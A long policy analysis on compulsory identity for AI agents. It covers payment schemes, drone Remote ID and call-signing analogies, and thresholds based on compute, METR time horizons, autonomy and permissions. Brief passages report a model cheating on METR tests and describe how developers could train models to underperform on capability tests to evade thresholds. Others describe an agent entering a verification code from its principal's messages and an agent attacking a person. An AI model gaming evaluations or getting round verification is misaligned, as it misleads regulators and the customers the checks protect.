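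An undeclared agent in the customer's own browser is much harder to recognise. Loosemore (2026) explains in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that the website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. The site has to look for subtler differences, such as the rhythm of the clicks. Amazon said that many engineers spent significant time separating Comet's traffic from that of ordinary customers, but the barrier they then built lasted less than a day.

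A mill with a small web shop could not afford such work. The work would also risk turning away real people, since customers who use assistive software may move through a page in ways that look automated. Loosemore points out that even when a site correctly infers that software is clicking, it cannot tell whether the customer authorised the purchase.

He therefore recommends that services verify signed evidence when an agent presents it, and separately limit what any visitor can do in one step. Before accepting an order as large as forty tonnes of flour, for example, the mill could ask the account holder for fresh confirmation, then send her a receipt and give her time to cancel. These measures would stop many unwanted orders, whether a person or an agent placed them, but they would not help the mill find an operator who used a false name.

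### Payment networks as enforcers

Even an agent that passes for a customer has to pay, so payment is a promising place to enforce an ID requirement. Card networks can do this without new legislation, because their rules bind banks by contract and the banks pass the rules on to shops. In October 2015, for instance, the big American card networks began assigning the loss from certain kinds of counterfeit fraud to whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chip technology. Many shops bought new terminals as a result.

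Visa, Mastercard and Google announced payment schemes for agents in 2025. The schemes differ in how they connect a purchase to an agent and to the customer's wishes.

| Scheme | What identifies the agent | What records the customer's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Visa: Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed requests, which the shop can check against keys of agents that Visa has approved | Instructions from the customer, which Visa can compare with the purchase |
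| Mastercard: Agent Pay | A token that replaces the card number and belongs to a registered agent | Consent and limits linked to the token |
| Google: Agent Payments Protocol | The agent's credentials, if the other parties trust them | "Mandates", signed statements of what the customer wants to buy |

Google's protocol comes closest to an authority record. For example, the baker might sign an intent mandate authorizing her agent to buy a particular mixer for less than $400 before a set date. If the agent later finds it for $380, the shop supplies a signed cart with the item and the total. If the baker is asleep and cannot sign the cart herself, the agent relies on the intent mandate. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and that she was not present.

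If she disputes the charge, the bank can compare the cart with what she signed. Shops have an incentive to ask for the mandate because they often bear the loss when a customer successfully disputes an online card payment. A hijacked agent could still stay within the mandate and choose a dishonest seller who sends nothing. She would then have the same refund rights as any other customer.

These schemes began as optional. An agent without a token or a mandate can enter an ordinary card number, and the bank will apply its usual fraud checks and may approve the payment. The networks could discourage this by charging more for such payments or by making the shop bear more of the losses, as they did with chip cards, or they could refuse the payments altogether. All of these measures require someone to notice that an agent paid.

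Bank supervisors could require these checks too, but US supervisors have moved cautiously. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the model risk guidance that supervisors revised in April excludes agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". That guidance covers the models banks themselves use, so even if it had included agents, it would not have told banks how to treat a customer's agent.

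Loosemore sees the early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together. He is less sure that this approach will work for services such as benefits or housing. A purchase is unusually easy to limit because it has a price, a seller and a date. An instruction to challenge a housing decision, for example, has no obvious equivalent of a spending limit such as "no more than $400".

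### Saved cards and cryptocurrency

The simplest way around these schemes is for the agent to use the customer's own account. When the Assistant buys the rolling pin, Amazon charges the card that the baker saved there. Her bank sees a normal purchase by a regular customer, so a rule requiring banks to decline agents without credentials would not stop it. Perplexity takes no part in the payment, so the card network has no contract through which to penalise it for the purchase.

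The bank could ask the baker to confirm the payment on her phone, but if it sent a code by text or email, an agent that could read her messages might enter the code itself. A fingerprint check would be harder to get around. Neither method would show the bank or the shop that an agent had placed the order.

Payment rules would therefore mostly affect agents that pay in their own right, and would have little effect on an agent that uses its principal's account. That account can already be traced to a real person, unless somebody stole it, but it doesn't show which agent acted or within what limits. A log kept by the browser's maker could supply some of that information.

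Cryptocurrency creates a more serious gap because anyone, including an agent, can create a wallet by generating a pair of keys, without a bank or identification. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could earn money in the informal economy and store it in hidden wallets. They consider cryptocurrency particularly dangerous because payments are irreversible, there is no built-in way to identify users, and proper oversight is lacking. Overly strict limits on bank and card payments might push more agents towards cryptocurrency.

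An agent's choices would still be limited. Few ordinary shops accept cryptocurrency, and in many countries exchanges must verify their customers before converting it into dollars or euros. The agent could not buy from a mill that takes only bank transfers. But an agent that wants to rent a server from a careless host, or pay another agent for stolen passwords, may never need an exchange. Payment controls would therefore work better against an agent that buys flour than against one working for a criminal.

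Hadfield and colleagues doubt that governments could extend identity checks across the whole economy, because the checks would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. This could prevent an agent from using cryptocurrency on its own initiative, but it would not stop a principal who authorises it for a bad purpose or retrains an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

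A ban on all cryptocurrency payments by agents would also go further than necessary. Google's protocol has an extension for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, so a stablecoin payment can come with a signed mandate. A law could require businesses that accept cryptocurrency from agents to ask for a mandate, though this would be difficult to apply to recipients who do not want to know who is paying.

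### Would identification strengthen the largest platforms?

The strongest commercial objection to compulsory identification is that it would give a company like Amazon an easy way to exclude its rivals. Amazon has a $68.6 billion advertising business that depends on shoppers seeing ads while they browse, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. An agent that goes straight to a product skips those ads. Amazon says it also has to filter out agents' visits before it bills advertisers, who pay only for human attention. If every agent had to identify itself, Amazon could recognise its competitors' agents without the engineering work it needed to detect Perplexity's Comet browser.

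Perplexity has an obvious interest in making this argument, but others share its concern about Amazon's legal claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the browser maker Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The appeal court found that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

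The harm from refusals would depend on how many shops refuse. Chris Jones, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, found that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were very keen to deal with agents. A small shop that turned agents away would lose sales to competitors. Amazon can refuse them more easily, because many customers would rather give up the agent than Amazon. Loosemore reports that most of the visits American shops received through AI services in 2025 came from people researching products, so the market is still new. Excluding agents now could do lasting damage, because customers have not yet settled on one.

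The usual reply is to pair identification with a duty not to discriminate, as the AI AGENT Act would do for registered agents on very large platforms. Amazon could then require Comet to identify itself, but could refuse it access only for faults that Amazon would not accept in its own agents, such as a serious security flaw.

Advertising would be a harder case for the regulator. If Amazon's own agent showed customers sponsored products, Amazon could require every other agent to show them too. The rule would treat all agents alike, but it would remove one of the main reasons to use an independent one. The regulator could instead let Amazon charge other agents for lost advertising revenue, but would then have to stop Amazon from setting a fee so high that it amounted to refusing access. These decisions would take time, and a start-up may run out of money before it wins an appeal.

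The duty on agents to identify themselves and the duty on platforms to admit them should at least begin on the same day. If the identification duty began a year earlier, Amazon could spend that year blocking the agents it liked least. A platform's size also matters, because a duty to admit every identified agent may be reasonable for Amazon but would be excessive for a mill that sells flour to forty bakeries and prefers to take orders by telephone.

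Another option is a credential that confirms an independent body has checked the agent and can trace its principal, without revealing to the shop which company built it. Amazon would then find it harder to single out Perplexity, although it might still recognise Comet from its behaviour. Amazon also couldn't use the credential to block one browser with a known flaw, so the independent body would have to withdraw the credentials of unsafe agents quickly, and someone would have to supervise that body.

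Visa and Mastercard would need similar supervision if their credentials became compulsory, since they would decide which agents could pay at most shops. They have less reason than Amazon to keep agents out, because they earn money whichever agent makes the purchase. But a student who builds her own shopping agent may be unable to afford a security audit designed for large companies. Published criteria and a cheap way to register a low-value agent would matter more to her than a right of appeal.

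## What identification duties achieved for drones and telephone calls

The United States already requires most drones to broadcast an ID while they fly and most telephone companies to digitally sign their customers' calls. Both duties have applied for several years, so they offer some evidence of how well a compulsory agent ID might work. In both cases the IDs arrived well before the authorities could make good use of them, and the available figures do not show that identification alone reduced dangerous flights or fraudulent calls.

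### What a drone broadcasts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, published its Remote ID rule for drones in January 2021. The FAA calls Remote ID a "digital license plate", according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The drone broadcasts a unique identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the time over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and nearby phones and other receivers can pick up the signal.

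The signal also helps find the pilot. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the position of its control station, while an older drone with an add-on module broadcasts its takeoff point. A drone with neither may fly only in areas the FAA has approved for such flights, usually at the request of a flying club or a school.

If someone flies a drone over a crowded stadium, an officer with the right app can read its identifier and walk to the control station. The signal does not include the operator's name, so someone has to look up the identifier in the FAA's registration database, which the public cannot search. Chan and colleagues suggest much the same arrangement for AI agents.

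The Remote ID rule covers every drone that must be registered. Drones flown only for fun are exempt if they weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2023), drones flown under Part 107, the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights, need Remote ID whatever they weigh. A woman with a 240-gram drone can therefore film her children on the beach without Remote ID, but she needs it to film a house for an estate agent. Weight is a rough measure of how badly a falling drone could hurt someone, but a poor measure of how much its camera invades people's privacy.

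Manufacturers do much of the work. With limited exceptions, they must build Remote ID into drones intended for American airspace and declare to the FAA that each model complies. The FAA's *Remote ID toolkit* explains that the agency specifies the result and lets companies propose the technical method. One exception is for home-built drones, which the FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines as those an individual built solely for education or recreation. The builder need not design a Remote ID system, but if the drone is heavy enough to need registration, she must attach a Remote ID module or fly it only within an approved area.

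### Enforcement delays and two-day lookups

The FAA's December 2019 proposal would have required drones to report over the internet as well as by radio. The agency dropped the internet requirement after acknowledging that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties. Manufacturers then had until 16 September 2022 to comply, and pilots until 16 September 2023. The FAA said it might not penalise manufacturers for breaches before mid-December 2022. As the pilots' deadline arrived, it conceded that compliance might be "difficult or impossible" for many of them and held back enforcement until 16 March 2024, more than three years after it published the rule.

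GAO did not try to measure how many drones comply. The FAA estimated that there were about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022, but it based these figures on registrations, which don't show how many owners never registered.

The audit did examine whether police could use the IDs, and in early 2024 most could not. The state, local and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID. An officer who had read a drone's identifier had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also helped investigate drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, too late for police to act during a stadium event. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said this process would significantly delay their response. The FAA was also giving about 6,000 inspectors and technicians access to the database, but it had not yet told the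 police. Even this wider access would not have provided answers in real time.

Progress since then has been slow. When people reported mysterious drones across the American Northeast in late 2024, local police still could not search the registry themselves, according to Fox News. By May 2026 the FAA had launched DiSCVR, a search tool for police, according to Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies*. By then, pilots had been required to broadcast identification for more than two and a half years.

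Police also needed legal powers to detect and stop drones. In December 2025 Congress allowed trained state and local officers to track drones and, in limited circumstances, disable them. Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that officers can qualify online to track drones but must train in person with the FBI before they may disable them. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department was still clarifying which detection technologies police can use without breaking surveillance law, according to *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026).

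The Remote ID rule remains in force, and the FAA is working on a separate rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. In January it reopened consultation on the location-tracking part of that separate rule, according to FedScoop's *DOT reopens drone-related RFI amid plans for new FAA office* (2026). Gayed's *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (2026) notes that the final version had still not appeared on 30 November, a week before Congress's deadline.

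### How a telephone company signs a call

A fraudster can make the baker's phone display her bank's number, a trick called spoofing. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required telephone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for checking the number a caller displays. The rollout was roughly five years old in May 2026, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). Trusty is a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator.

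The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes how it works. The caller's telephone company creates a small signed file containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade called an attestation. It attaches the file to the call, along with the address of the public key needed to check the signature. Any companies in between pass the file along. The company that serves the baker verifies the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

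The grade shows how much the signing company claims to know:

| Attestation | Does it know the customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

A fraudster who rents a number in his own name can properly receive an A, so the grade does not mean that the caller is honest. The baker also cannot tell from the grade who is calling. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that companies that display an A-level mark on a customer's phone should also display a verified name.

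A company needs a certificate to sign calls and must renew it periodically. An industry body, STI-GA, sets the conditions and can withdraw a company's authorisation. It reports that more than 1,900 companies take part (STI-GA, 2026). The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, in which companies must describe how they prevent illegal calls, had 10,872 entries in April 2026. Some companies that do not sign are exempt, such as resellers without their own network equipment.

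### Why most calls still arrive unsigned

Only about 42% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Of all calls, 30.1% had A-level attestation, 3.3% had B and 8.3% had C. TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects its data from the companies that use it, so its sample may not represent the whole country. TNS (2026), which sells robocall protection, found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

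The main reason is that the signature can travel only over internet-based networks, and many smaller companies still use older circuits. A call to the baker that crosses one of these circuits loses its signature, even if her phone company and the caller's have both done everything right. The share of signed calls between smaller carriers dropped by nearly 25% in 2024, according to TNS (2025), which also reported that robocallers were exploiting the older circuits. TransNexus suspects, in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, that some providers send calls over these circuits to hide that they signed them.

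More than half of calls are unsigned, so the baker's telephone company cannot treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud without blocking thousands of honest callers. The FCC has proposed banning companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks, which would make a missing signature a more reliable sign of fraud.

### Unwanted calls with valid signatures

Many fraudulent calls carry a signature. The FCC did not measure the problem itself but cites several estimates from companies and trade groups. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A grade. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. An A on a spoofed call is always wrong, but a B may not be, because a company may give one without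 confirming the number.

In the best-documented case, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The cryptography worked as intended, but Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers, and had signed that claim without checking it.

Telephone companies also have a financial reason not to check, since they earn money from the calls they carry. TRUSTe's privacy certificates had a similar weakness. An issuer of agent IDs could develop it too if operators paid for the IDs and could easily switch to a less demanding issuer.

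Resale makes it harder to check who is calling. If a business buys its telephone service from a reseller, the company that signs its calls may know only the reseller. The chain may include several resellers, each relying on the one before. The same could happen when an agent delegates work to sub-agents. An ID issuer might verify the software company at the start of the chain and know nothing about the customer who gave the instruction.

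### Did signing reduce robocalls?

The FCC received 906,622 complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But complaints are a weak measure of how many calls people receive, because some people stop reporting them and others never see the calls their phones block. The period also began before most companies had to sign calls. Over the same years, the FCC required companies to block certain calls, help trace suspicious ones and file plans for preventing them. Signing may have contributed to the decrease, but the complaint figures cannot separate its effect from that of the other measures.

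TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reports that the share of unwanted robocalls coming from the seven largest carriers fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, and credits STIR/SHAKEN. This is plausible, because these carriers had gone furthest in adopting it. However, a falling share does not mean that people received fewer robocalls. The share would also fall if callers moved to smaller carriers, and TNS's later finding about the older circuits suggests that some did.

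The FCC's first official evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN, in 2022, judged only whether the system could authenticate caller ID, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The FCC found that it could, though some companies might be applying the standards incorrectly, according to TransNexus' summary, *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. The agency did not ask until 2025 whether it should also consider the system's effect on illegal calls.

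More recent evidence suggests that the benefit is limited. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that the FCC's measures together have reduced some forms of spoofing but have not fully stopped scam calls, particularly from overseas. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the number of signed robocalls was mostly level.

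Cutting off the companies that carry illegal calls may do more to stop those calls than signing does. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies from its database for ignoring requests to help trace suspected robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Other companies then had two days to block all traffic from those eight. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. Removal from the database is a working version of the off-switch that Hadfield proposes for agents.

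Removing carriers is promising because a small number of them seem to carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a telecoms company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. But the number of carriers removed does not show how many illegal calls this prevented, and the owner of a banned company can start another under a new name. To make this harder, the FCC has proposed that companies collect the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of a business whose calls they accept, and ask about earlier investigations.

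### Which features carry over to agents

A company that sells ready-to-use agents is the closest match to a drone manufacturer. It could build in an ID as drone makers do, and China already expects this for agents that come installed on phones. The comparison is much weaker for self-hosted agents, because an open-source agent stripped of its ID can spread to thousands of users, while removing Remote ID from a drone alters only that drone.

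A drone's weight is also easy to check and rarely changes. By contrast, the baker's agent becomes much more dangerous when she connects it to her bank account, even though its software hasn't changed. A threshold for agents would therefore need other measures, which a regulator would have to check more than once. The other half of the drone test, whether the owner is flying for fun, is easier to copy but would exempt some agents that should be covered. MJ Rathbun's operator called the agent a social experiment, and a court might well have accepted it as a hobby.

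The position of the control station is often the most useful part of a drone's signal, because an officer can find the pilot without waiting for a registry lookup. An AI agent's operator may be on another continent, so their location would help a website much less. The agent's ID would need to lead to a contact who can shut the agent down quickly.

A missing ID also reveals less about an agent than about a drone. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI pick out unregistered drones that could have a criminal purpose. This works because an officer can see the drone overhead and notice that it is not broadcasting. A website's operator often cannot tell that an undeclared agent is an agent, and even then would learn little from a missing ID until most legitimate agents had one.

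The web has no complete equivalent of the telephone company either. A call to the baker has to pass through a telephone company, which may accept calls only from companies listed in the FCC's database. Her agent can reach the mill's web shop over any internet connection, and nobody in between has to vouch for it. Banks, card networks and cloud hosts come closest, but they deal only with agents that need money or rented computers.

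### How to phase in a duty

The drone rule sensibly required manufacturers to comply a year before pilots. A law on agents could likewise start with the companies that build and host them, so that users could easily get an ID before they needed one. But the people who have to read the IDs should be ready too. A legislature could make the users' deadline depend on a working lookup service, tested with police forces and small businesses, instead of fixing a date years in advance.

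Temporary exemptions need an end date. The FCC refused to prolong the extension for small telephone companies beyond June 2023. By December 2025 only two hardship extensions remained, one for companies that cannot get the token needed for a certificate and one for small companies that originate calls by satellite (FCC, 2025). The exemption for older networks lasted longer, and routing a call through one became a way to remove its signature. The equivalent for AI would be an exemption for agents that use an ordinary browser and their owner's login. It would spare many harmless users at first, but companies that wanted to avoid identification would redesign their agents to qualify.

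The legislature should also decide at the start how it will judge success. It could record fraud losses and complaints about agents for a year before the duty begins, then introduce the duty in some sectors before others. If losses fell only where the duty applied, that would be much better evidence that it worked than a national decline. Researchers would still have to check whether the fraud had moved to the other sectors.

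### Putting the duty on intermediaries

The FCC gives a practical argument for regulating telephone companies more strictly than their customers. The United States had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, but only about 11,000 companies in the database. The same argument favours placing most duties for AI agents on banks, card networks and cloud hosts instead of on everyone who runs an agent. A regulator can inspect a few thousand companies, and each already knows something about its customers.

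The telephone figures also show why the regulator should not trust what intermediaries report without checking it. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave the top rating, an A, to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave it to 57% of theirs. If a law on agents exempted small hosts, dishonest operators would probably move to them. It would be better to give small hosts a shared checking service, apply the same rules to everyone, and quickly exclude hosts that repeatedly vouch for fraudsters.

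### Tracing harm and preventing it

An ID can prevent harm by deterring people who expect to be found. This should work best on careless people with something to lose, such as a hobbyist who flies a drone too close to an airport. Even a slow lookup can deter them, because they can still be fined two weeks later. An ID does much less to deter a fraudster abroad or someone using another person's ID.

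To prevent harm, somebody has to check an agent's ID and refuse the agent before it acts. Telephone companies can do this with calls because they verify the signature before the phone rings, but they can reject a call with confidence only if the attestation grades are reliable. Timing matters even more for agents, which can place hundreds of orders in a minute. If a baker's agent orders forty tonnes of flour and the police look it up two days later, they may find the baker, but the mill may already have delivered the flour. To avoid the loss, the mill would have to check the agent's spending limit before accepting the order, and neither Remote ID nor STIR/SHAKEN includes a record of such limits.

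## Where a threshold could sit

Most proposals for compulsory agent IDs would cover only some agents, so a legislature would need a threshold. It could base one on the computing power behind the model, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, the agent's autonomy, the permissions it holds, or the act it attempts. Computing power and revenue are fairly easy to measure but are poor indicators of the damage a particular agent could do. Permissions and acts are much more directly related to that damage. But no single party can see all of an agent's permissions, and a check on an act works only if the counterparty realises that an agent is attempting it.

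### Training compute and developer revenue

A legislature could base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and borrow a number from existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for "frontier" models ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Neither threshold triggers a duty to give agents IDs.

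A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put the model above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A regulator could check the calculation against the company's records, which makes a compute threshold almost as convenient as the 250-gram threshold for drones.

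But a compute threshold treats every use of a model alike. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, argues that the risk depends on where people use the system and how much control they keep. The mill also cannot check a model's compute figure when an order arrives, because it would first have to know which model placed the order, and it would normally learn that only from an ID.

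A developer could avoid the duty by stopping training just below the compute threshold. It could also train a smaller model on examples written by a large one. The smaller model would gain some of the large model's skills with much less compute, and could stay below the threshold unless the law also counts the large model's work. Or the developer could let a model below the threshold spend longer on each task, which often improves the results without further training.

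California also uses revenue, placing additional duties on a frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accountants can establish this once a year, and counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Like the AI AGENT Act's figure of 50 million customers, revenue measures a company's size, which is a reasonable way to decide who can afford the paperwork. But a start-up could release a very capable model before it had earned anything, and an organisation that gives its models away might never reach the threshold.

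Revenue works even less well as a threshold for operators. MJ Rathbun's operator probably earned nothing from the agent, so a revenue threshold would have exempted them.

### An eight-hour line on METR's scale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. METR calculates it from the agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks.

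Suppose a law required an ID for every agent whose model had a 50% horizon of at least eight hours, about one working day. It would sort four recent models as follows:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Position against an eight-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes, before METR corrected its method in March 2026 | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours, after the correction | Above |
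| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating | Above |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Above |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the figure from a report in The Information and adds that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

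If a legislature had set the threshold at eight hours in January 2026 because Opus 4.5 was safely below it, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it when it came out in February. The March correction then lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A model measured at nine hours could have dropped to 7.2, and its users would no longer have had to carry an ID even though the model had not changed.

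GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's tests, and METR did not regard any of its three figures for the model as robust. All three are above eight hours, so the model would exceed an eight-hour threshold however its cheating was scored. Whether it exceeded a 40-hour threshold would depend on the scoring. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. For an ID requirement, there is a case for counting it as success, because an agent that gets around the rules of a test may get around other rules too. A statute that used METR's scale would have to specify in advance how to score cheating.

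The choice of tasks matters at least as much. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used for its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so an eight-hour threshold would have been near the limit of what they could measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated collection contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR still describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their post.

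Human working time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A ten-minute threshold could separate two models of nearly equal ability. An eight-hour threshold is less affected by this problem because it is outside that range.

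The same generation of models looks weaker on the work that AI companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By this measure, the agents would fall below a threshold set at 50% success on eight-hour tasks. The result also depends on the type of work, since the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and in 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

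Raising the required success rate widens the gap further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The second figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference is justified, because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But an operator who wanted to avoid a rule with an eight-hour threshold could still find credible evidence that its model fell below it.

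METR's software tasks may also be a poor measure of other skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More importantly for an ID duty, a harmful task can be short. A person with the password can empty a bank account in ten minutes, and MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was a blog post.

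### When the line reaches downloadable models

A capability threshold written for a few large laboratories would soon apply to hobbyists too. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Opus 4.6 was above the eight-hour line in February, so by that estimate comparable models would have been free to download by about June.

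The November figures support the same conclusion. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a four-month lag is slightly more than one doubling, so with the best closed models at about 40 hours, the best downloadable ones would be at around 18. That figure is extrapolated, and the lag on METR's tasks may differ from Epoch's general estimate, but 18 hours is well above eight. A student who rented a server powerful enough to run such a model would be under the same duty as OpenAI.

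Hadfield wrote that open-weight models fell outside the frontier because they were then considerably smaller than GPT-4. A threshold based on what models can do would not separate open-weight models from frontier models for long.

### Who would do the measuring

Capability is harder for a regulator to establish than compute, because someone has to run the model through a long series of tests. The score may also be published late. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. METR's update with the figure for the older GPT-6 Astra came three days later. A user of the newer model would have had to guess whether the law covered it, although the guess would be easy at these capability levels.

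Developers could test their models before release and report the result, but outsiders would need access to check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide how much access to give groups such as METR. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic this autumn assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. A law could give a regulator the right to see such evidence in confidence, but the people affected by the threshold would still have to trust the regulator's account of the result.

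The test is fairly easy to evade. A developer could test the model with poor tools, or train it to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. A user can also fine-tune the model (train it further) after the test. Chan and colleagues recommend that a fine-tuned system get a new identifier, since it may behave differently from the original. That is practical when a company provides the fine-tuning service, but if a student fine-tuned a downloaded model at home, nobody else would know or measure the result.

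### Degree of autonomy

Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision. At level 5, it decides what to do and carries it out with minimal human involvement. The level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how much of the outside world the agent can reach.

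Interface's proposal borrows from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car drives itself. Users would remain largely responsible for agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3, and developers would take on more of the responsibility at levels 4 and 5. Interface suggests registries for agents with advanced autonomy but does not specify the level at which an agent should need an ID. Level 4 would be a natural choice, because a counterparty has more need to reach someone when no user is watching.

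An agent's level of autonomy is hard to measure. Interface itself describes realistic tests of autonomy as an open research problem, since they would have to account for the agent's tools, the limits on its use and how people work with it. A single setting can also change the level. If the baker switches off payment confirmations, the same agent may move from level 3 to level 4. She knows this, and the company that runs the agent may know it, but the orders look the same to the mill as before.

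An operator could nominally stay below level 4 by keeping a confirmation button and having a person or another program click it every time. Genuine approval steps would be welcome, and Interface expects developers to add them if the law treats highly autonomous agents more strictly. An ID duty would create a similar incentive. But close supervision makes an agent safer only if the supervisor means well, and a swindler who reads and approves every message his agent sends would be under the threshold.

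### Permissions held

A law based on permissions would set the threshold by what an agent can do with the tools, accounts, money and networks it has. One possible line is the ability to spend money or to change anything on a system that the principal does not control. The baker's agent would cross that line when she connects her bank account.

This measure can apply before anything goes wrong, and it follows the agent's actual power more closely than compute does. It would also give people a reason to limit their agents. If the law exempted agents that can spend no more than €50 a month, the baker could put that cap on the agent's card and avoid the duty. Her bank would enforce the cap even if the agent's software malfunctioned.

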